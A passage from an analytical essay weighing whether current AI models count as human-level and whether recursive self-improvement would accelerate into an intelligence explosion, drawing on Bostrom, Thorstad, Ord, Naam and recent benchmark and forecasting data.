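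Mitchell gives other reasons why test scores can mislead. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. People who write tests for humans also assume that no one taking them has memorised a large part of the Internet.

Tests closer to ordinary work leave more room for improvement. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks in real software, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Sol had scored 53.6 percent on the first and 18.1 percent on the second.

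### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Some researchers think the sceptics are arguing about something that has already happened. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They started from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, it runs roughly like this:

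1. General intelligence means breadth across many fields and real competence in each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking, since no individual person is perfect or has mastered everything.
2. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, and the same standard should apply to machines.
3. The evidence comes in levels: ordinary conversation and basic literacy, then expert performance such as olympiad medals, then revolutionary discoveries.
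4. Language models have reached the first two levels, and people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected to the second step. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence. Edward Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, in Catholic World Report, similarly separates what intelligence is from how to detect it. Both points concern whether a machine should be called intelligent. As with Searle's room, a machine that behaved intelligently without being intelligent could still design better machines.

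Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, sees a different asymmetry. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers built language models to predict words, and he thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without mentioning intelligence. By the same argument, a complete theory of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent either. Like Larson, he is also too quick to infer what a network can do from how engineers trained it.

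*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the most relevant reply because it is partly about performance. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and his colleagues have weakened the definition to success on tests. In one experiment they cite, language models often gave news sources the same ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently, a difference that would matter in a newsroom or a hospital.

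Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, but this is a forecast, and firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

Chen and his colleagues are also not entirely consistent about the definition. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that they begin by including nearly everything a human can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias in favour of humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift from "general intelligence" to the technical term AGI, and suggests that the question itself may be the larger problem.

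The disagreement grew louder after the release of Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but when reporters questioned him he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026). ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking score, declined to call Astra AGI. It had said before any model succeeded that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test uses games with fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

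Much of the dispute comes from the use of different definitions.

| What AGI has to do | Verdict in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Already achieved, according to Chen and his colleagues |
| Match the range and skill of a well-educated adult (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize doesn't claim it for Astra |
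| Outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Brockman says yes for AGI in general, without showing that Astra meets this definition |
| Ten demanding feats listed by Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage | One or two, by Marcus's estimate for Astra |

These definitions differ most in whom they compare the machine with. Someone who knows law usually doesn't know chemistry, so a machine can have broader abilities than any one person and still be worse than a good lawyer at law and a good chemist at chemistry. Chen and his colleagues compare the machine with an individual. The singularity argument depends on a more demanding comparison, because a machine has to equal the specialists who design machines before it can take over their work. If human level means doing at least as well as people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, the published results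 don't show that Astra has reached it.

LeCun would prefer to abandon the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people aren't general either, because evolution specialised them for survival, and that even Magnus Carlsen plays chess badly compared with a computer. The paper replaces AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important task they do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument, saying that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time and memory, and the paper answers that real brains don't have enough of either.

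The objection to the word "general" is probably right, but changing the word makes little difference to the singularity, because a machine that could learn to surpass people at everything important would do more than match them.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) questions the generality of human minds for the opposite purpose. Mitchell and two co-authors had argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", by applying a few general ideas in many fields. The 2026 paper replies that most human expertise is narrow and brittle, so this standard would exclude most intelligent human action, and that a machine made of millions of specialised modules should count as AGI. Such a machine would still need some way to handle problems that no single module covers. People can do this, though imperfectly, and the sceptics want to see machines do it too.

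### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that sceptics choose a test, watch a machine pass it, and then choose another. They are partly right. In his 2025 post, Marcus wrote that hopes that language models would bring AGI close had collapsed, and less than a year later he called Astra a genuine advance.

But a test can also fail to measure what its designers intended. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Rejecting chess as a test of general intelligence was therefore justified. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends this reasoning to all current tests, arguing that better scores aren't evidence that a system meets the structural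 requirements for general intelligence. Like Allen and Greaves, a critic who argues this has to name something that a system without the required structure can't do.

A fairer test is whether a critic says in advance what would change his mind. Marcus did this in his 2024 bet with Brundage. If AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include learning new video games quickly and writing long programs without errors, but also making a Nobel-calibre discovery, which hardly any human can do. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if machines had reached the level of most people.

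Chollet deliberately changes his benchmark as AI improves. He said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, so each new version of ARC-AGI is an attempt to find such tasks. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement. Those abilities are important, but they aren't easy for ordinary people. If the next tests are hard for nearly everyone, they will no longer show that machines lack something most humans have.

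Hofstadter changed his mind. In June 2022 he described GPT-3 as clueless because it answered absurd questions seriously, such as what the world record was for walking across the English Channel. In an interview a year later, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse people, which he had thought was hundreds of years away. He still thought an essay GPT-4 wrote in his name was hollow. His earlier doubts came from a detailed theory of how minds use analogies, and he concluded that the progress of language models counted against that theory, though his reversal doesn't prove that present methods will succeed.

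### What researchers expect

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published in March 2025 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The result shows that LeCun and Marcus are not isolated, but the question covered only the approaches of 2024 or early 2025, not whether machines could ever reach human level. Someone who thought progress would need reasoning models with better memory and tools could have answered "unlikely" and still have expected AGI soon.

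The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

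In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with outstanding records.

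These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make it sound closer than the experts think it is. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80 percent). The institute also warns that, judging by recent test results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The remaining 20 percent is the probability of no such agreement before 2100. It covers every possible cause, including a war, a long political halt to AI research and a panel that can't agree on whether the definition fits. The probability that experts give to machines never matching people must therefore be smaller.

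## Whether self-improving machines would accelerate

If machines reach human level, which the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thinks likely this century, they could take over AI research, including the design of their successors. Whether progress then speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Better machines do more and better research, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The data on crops and cancer trials measure only the second effect, because a better crop or cancer treatment can't do the research that leads to the next one.

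### The proportionality thesis

Thorstad points out that Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the proportionality thesis, which assumes that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence. Under this assumption, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer would be at least 10 percent better at design, so it would design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, intelligence would have grown more than a hundredfold.

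The thesis doesn't specify how long each step takes. At six months per step, 49 steps take more than 24 years, and at one month per step, about four. Even if the thesis is true, growth could slow if each step took longer than the last.

Chalmers thinks a 10 percent gain would probably bring much more than 10 percent in return. He points out that Alan Turing differed fairly little from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

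Chalmers can accept the last point, because Good's loop needs only machines that get better at designing machines. But Thorstad notes that the example then fails for another reason, which is that Turing's computers couldn't design anything. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, relies on a similar distinction. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, he thinks believers in the singularity confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve that intelligence. For example, a chess program that beats every human player can't write a better chess program. Walsh doesn't deny that machines will surpass people, but he denies that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow.

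### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom separates the two opposing effects in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a machine's optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster-than-exponential growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve.

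His numbers come from an example in which human designers, working at a constant pace, double a machine's intelligence every 18 months. Eventually the machine contributes as much to its own improvement as all of them together. If I is its intelligence, with I = 1 at that moment, then

dI/dt = k·(1 + I)·I

The 1 stands for the human designers' effort, the first I for the machine's own effort, and the second I for falling recalcitrance. If k is set to match the 18-month doubling, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows tenfold in 15.5 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

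The table shows what happens if only the assumption about recalcitrance changes. The growth exponent r comes from dx/dt = k·x^r and applies once the machine does most of the work of improving itself.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | r | Intelligence after 18 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom) | 2 | infinite | no value |
| Stays constant | 1 | 3 | 19 |
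| Rises in proportion | 0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The explosion therefore depends on falling recalcitrance, and Thorstad argues that Bostrom inferred this from a misreading of history. Bostrom cited Moore's law and software advances, assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research effort behind chips grew about 18-fold, so recalcitrance was rising. Thorstad also doubts that doubling a machine's transistors doubles its intelligence.

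Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, the first working copy of a human brain might be easy to speed up by leaving out unnecessary detail, and a machine could learn a great deal by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Language models are evidence for his view, since they have read far more than any person could and gained very broad knowledge without setting off an intelligence explosion.

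Bostrom also suggests that a single insight about software might produce superintelligence. That is possible, but as Thorstad says, the suggestion restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad gives five general reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively:

1. Sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence.
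2. Good ideas get harder to find.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into physical laws and scarce resources.
5. Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

One reader of *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, answers the demand for extraordinary evidence by pointing out that the world economy seems to have grown hyperbolically over the very long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, cites similar evidence in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the growth rate of the world population had been roughly proportional to its size. A larger population had more ideas, which improved technology and made it possible to feed even more people.

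That pattern ended in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. Richer families had fewer children, so better technology no longer increased the number of researchers at the old rate. Machines could restore the link, because a company that earns more from AI can run more copies of it. The historical record makes acceleration less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests, but only if machines can replace researchers.

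His second reason is that research productivity has fallen. He adds the example of new drugs, of which American regulators approved more than forty per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s. In a blog post, he inferred that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress must steadily slow even if machines do all the research. The same reader objected that this doesn't follow, because the machines' research output might grow faster than the difficulty.

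The reader is right, and we can state the point precisely using the growth exponent. Suppose that each time machines become twice as capable, they do research twice as fast, so a given amount of research takes half the time. The table uses the rates at which research became harder in chips and in the US economy.

| If AI research resembles | Research for each doubling | Time for each doubling | r |
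|---|---|---|---|
| A field with constant returns | the same as for the last | half as long as the last | 2 |
| Chips | 14% more | 43% shorter | 1.8 |
| The break-even case | twice as much | the same | 1 |
| The whole economy | almost nine times as much | more than four times as long | about −1.1 |

If AI research resembled chip research and the first doubling took a year, all the later doublings together would take only another 1.3 years under the formula. With a constant human research effort, the same returns would make each doubling slower than the last. Once machines do the research, falling research productivity prevents acceleration only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the one before, which means r is 1 or less.

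Bottlenecks could lower r by keeping more capable machines from speeding up research. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. If 99 percent becomes instantaneous, it is a hundred times faster. One slow step, such as building a chip factory, can therefore prevent infinite growth no matter how intelligent the machines become.

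Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. So although Thorstad's example is a good objection to Bostrom's curve, it gives little reason to expect an orderly future.

Physical constraints are most serious for hardware. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that chips overheat if too much energy flows through them. But better software can get more out of existing chips. These gains must have a limit too, but nobody knows how far away it is.

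For his fifth reason, Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that the computing power used in chess, Go, weather prediction and two other fields grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and that hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

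Ord's discussion of chess ratings shows why this argument is less decisive than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic. By the standard formula, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 to odds of a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises at a steady rate, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. It is correct to call the program's progress either linear or exponential, and the facts about chess don't favour either description.

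It is better to measure research than intelligence. We can find out whether the next improvement took less time than the last without deciding how many times more intelligent a machine is. The reader who raised long-run growth similarly suggests that the best case for an explosion concerns the amount of intellectual work machines can do. Vastly more such work could change the world even if no single machine were vastly more intelligent than a person.

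Another reader asked why the acceleration has to be sustained. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a sharp break in history. Whether the comparison holds depends on how capable machines are when the burst ends. If they were far better than people at science and strategy, people would have lost their lead even if the machines then stopped improving.

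### Do minds get harder to design faster than they improve?

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing minds rises steeply. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes him at length and replies.

In Naam's model, a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, that machine is four times as hard to build as a mind of intelligence 1. The machine can do twice as much work as its designer, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next machines reach about 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, and the series never passes 4. If difficulty rises with the cube, the limit is about 2.8. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence prevents runaway growth.

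The ceiling comes from assuming that resources are fixed and that each machine designs its successor from scratch. Gwern criticises the first assumption. If each machine has ten times as much computing power, the limit in the squared case rises from 4 to 40. If each machine instead builds on its predecessor's work, only the added difficulty counts, and intelligence rises in a straight line without a ceiling. In that case r is 0, so there is no explosion, but the machines still surpass their designers.

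Gwern also points out that machines rarely need an exact answer to the hardest version of a problem. Brains show diminishing returns too. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and they came to control the planet despite those diminishing returns.

A small advantage can also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent in one game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time.

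These examples show that machines could gain a decisive advantage despite steep difficulty, but they don't show that progress would accelerate. Gwern accepts this, and denies that a singularity ever required what Naam called "escape velocity". In Gwern's view, Good and Vinge only needed machines to end up much more intelligent than people. That is a fair reading of Vinge, but it weakens Good's prediction, because most people take an explosion to mean more than steady improvement.

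### How long each generation takes

In the growth equation, any r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, machines improve in steps, because people or machines have to design, train and test each new system. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

Suppose each generation adds the square of its ability (r = 2). Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If every generation takes six months, the machines reach 1,806 after two years, but they never reach infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. This holds however much ability grows per generation, as long as generation times don't shrink towards zero.

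Intelligence can become infinite in a finite time only if gener的 times shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the times shrink towards zero. When the total is finite, even a small constant gain per generation makes intelligence infinite. This most extreme kind of explosion therefore doesn't require the proportionality thesis, and the thesis can't produce one without rapidly shrinking generation times.

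Ord thinks the time between generations will almost certainly hit a minimum. Rewriting the software around a model might take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology takes decades. He thinks progress could plausibly start at the exponential pace of human research, speed up as machines take over, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

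Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite even with continuous improvement. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

An explosion is therefore hard to recognise from a few months of data. If a measure of ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the growth would be faster than exponential, but it could continue this way forever without reaching infinity. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. This would help, because shorter generation times are a clearer warning than rising test scores.

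### Estimates for AI software

Most recent research on this question concerns software, because a company can improve its programs without waiting for new factories. Economists ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Some writers also call this number r, but it differs from the growth exponent, though both give the same threshold for acceleration. Growth accelerates if doubling research effort doubles efficiency more than once and the research is done by AI workers that multiply as software improves.

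Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the data needed to estimate this return. They cite estimates that software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold, 3-fold or 10-fold a year, depending on the method and which parts of development it covers. Among the inputs, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for inputs. The combinations below are examples from these ranges.

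| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.9 |

Reasonable choices therefore fall on both sides of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay from Epoch AI, reaches the same result for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its estimates put substantial probability on returns above 1, but the ranges are wide and the data on research effort are poor. The essay calls for experiments, which seems right because more analysis of the same data won't narrow the ranges much.

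Eth and Davidson (2025) are more confident, arguing in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They think researchers could find ways around two obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires expensive computing.

The second obstacle, limited computing power for experiments, is harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A company with a million AI researchers but the same number of chips couldn't run a million times as many experiments. Its researchers could choose experiments more carefully, but how much this would help depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing.

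In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour and computing can replace each other, using the way AI companies divided their spending as prices changed. An intelligence explosion from software alone is plausible if the two are easily interchangeable, but the supply of chips will hold it back if companies need both in fairly fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

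Even a return above 1 wouldn't last forever. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its specific numbers. Their estimate is much more modest than Bostrom's figure of 18 months to infinity, although they take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

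### What the measurements show

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. This "time horizon" is based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

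Doubling times have shortened. Self-improvement is unlikely to be the main reason, because the change began in 2024, before AI systems wrote much of the code at AI companies. Spending and new training methods are better explanations.

The measure has also reached its ceiling. METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and in May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. Longer tasks would help, but they wouldn't solve another problem, which Ord raises. A system that is right 99 percent of the time makes a mistake on average once in 100 tasks, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes one in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, although accuracy is only one percentage point higher than at 99 percent. Similarly, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at certain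 kinds of computer work, but it wouldn't be infinitely intelligent.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score and has no such ceiling yet. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that progress almost doubled in speed after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, which shows little sign of further acceleration. However, an index point is not a natural unit, so a steady rise on this scale could be an accelerating one on another.

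In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's products and systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, so the share of work that machines do has risen much faster than the pace of progress.

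| Measure | Reported by | Latest change | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR, which tests other companies' models | from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours in under a year | Faster since 2024, but no longer readable at the top |
| Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, from many tests | about 16 points a year | Faster since 2024, steady since then |
| Work that Claude leads | Anthropic, about itself | from under 1% to 26% in six months | Fast automation, but no sustained doubling of progress |

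Bottlenecks would explain why automation hasn't had more effect. If machines do most of the programming but people still choose the experiments and wait for them to finish, faster programming saves only part of the time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software, where a program that runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check, and then progress slows until the other parts improve.

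They also calculated how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They estimate that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

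This is the most direct answer so far, but it is far from precise. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on self-reports. If the 9 percent is too high because it relies on self-reports, self-sustaining acceleration is further off than it seems. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

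They add that machines might improve rapidly at optimising software, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, but more slowly at medicine or management. More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips. This broader economic loop already operates at AI companies, but it is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take years to build.

### Has it already begun?

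Altman's July 2026 claim that the world is already in the singularity builds on his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that the takeoff had started and called the help AI gives to AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". That is a reasonable description of the evidence if "larval" means that people still do much of the work, but such help still falls short of Good's intelligence explosion.

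In a January 2026 discussion of how much AI had sped up programming, Elon Musk wrote that people had entered the singularity. Faster programming is a large change, but it isn't enough for a singularity. As the measurements above show, a tool can save a programmer weeks of work without making the next tool arrive any sooner.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. He and a colleague, Marina Favaro, use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for that kind of full automation. By their definition it has not happened yet, and Clark's forecast implies that he agrees.

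Cunningham and colleagues warn that even fully automating research wouldn't guarantee acceleration. If ideas got harder to find fast enough, progress could still slow each year. Naam is also unconvinced, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

A clear test would be to hold a company's staff and computing power constant and see whether its models still improved faster with each generation. AI companies are expanding both as quickly as they can, so even a sharp acceleration in the next few years could come from larger budgets rather than the loop that Good described.
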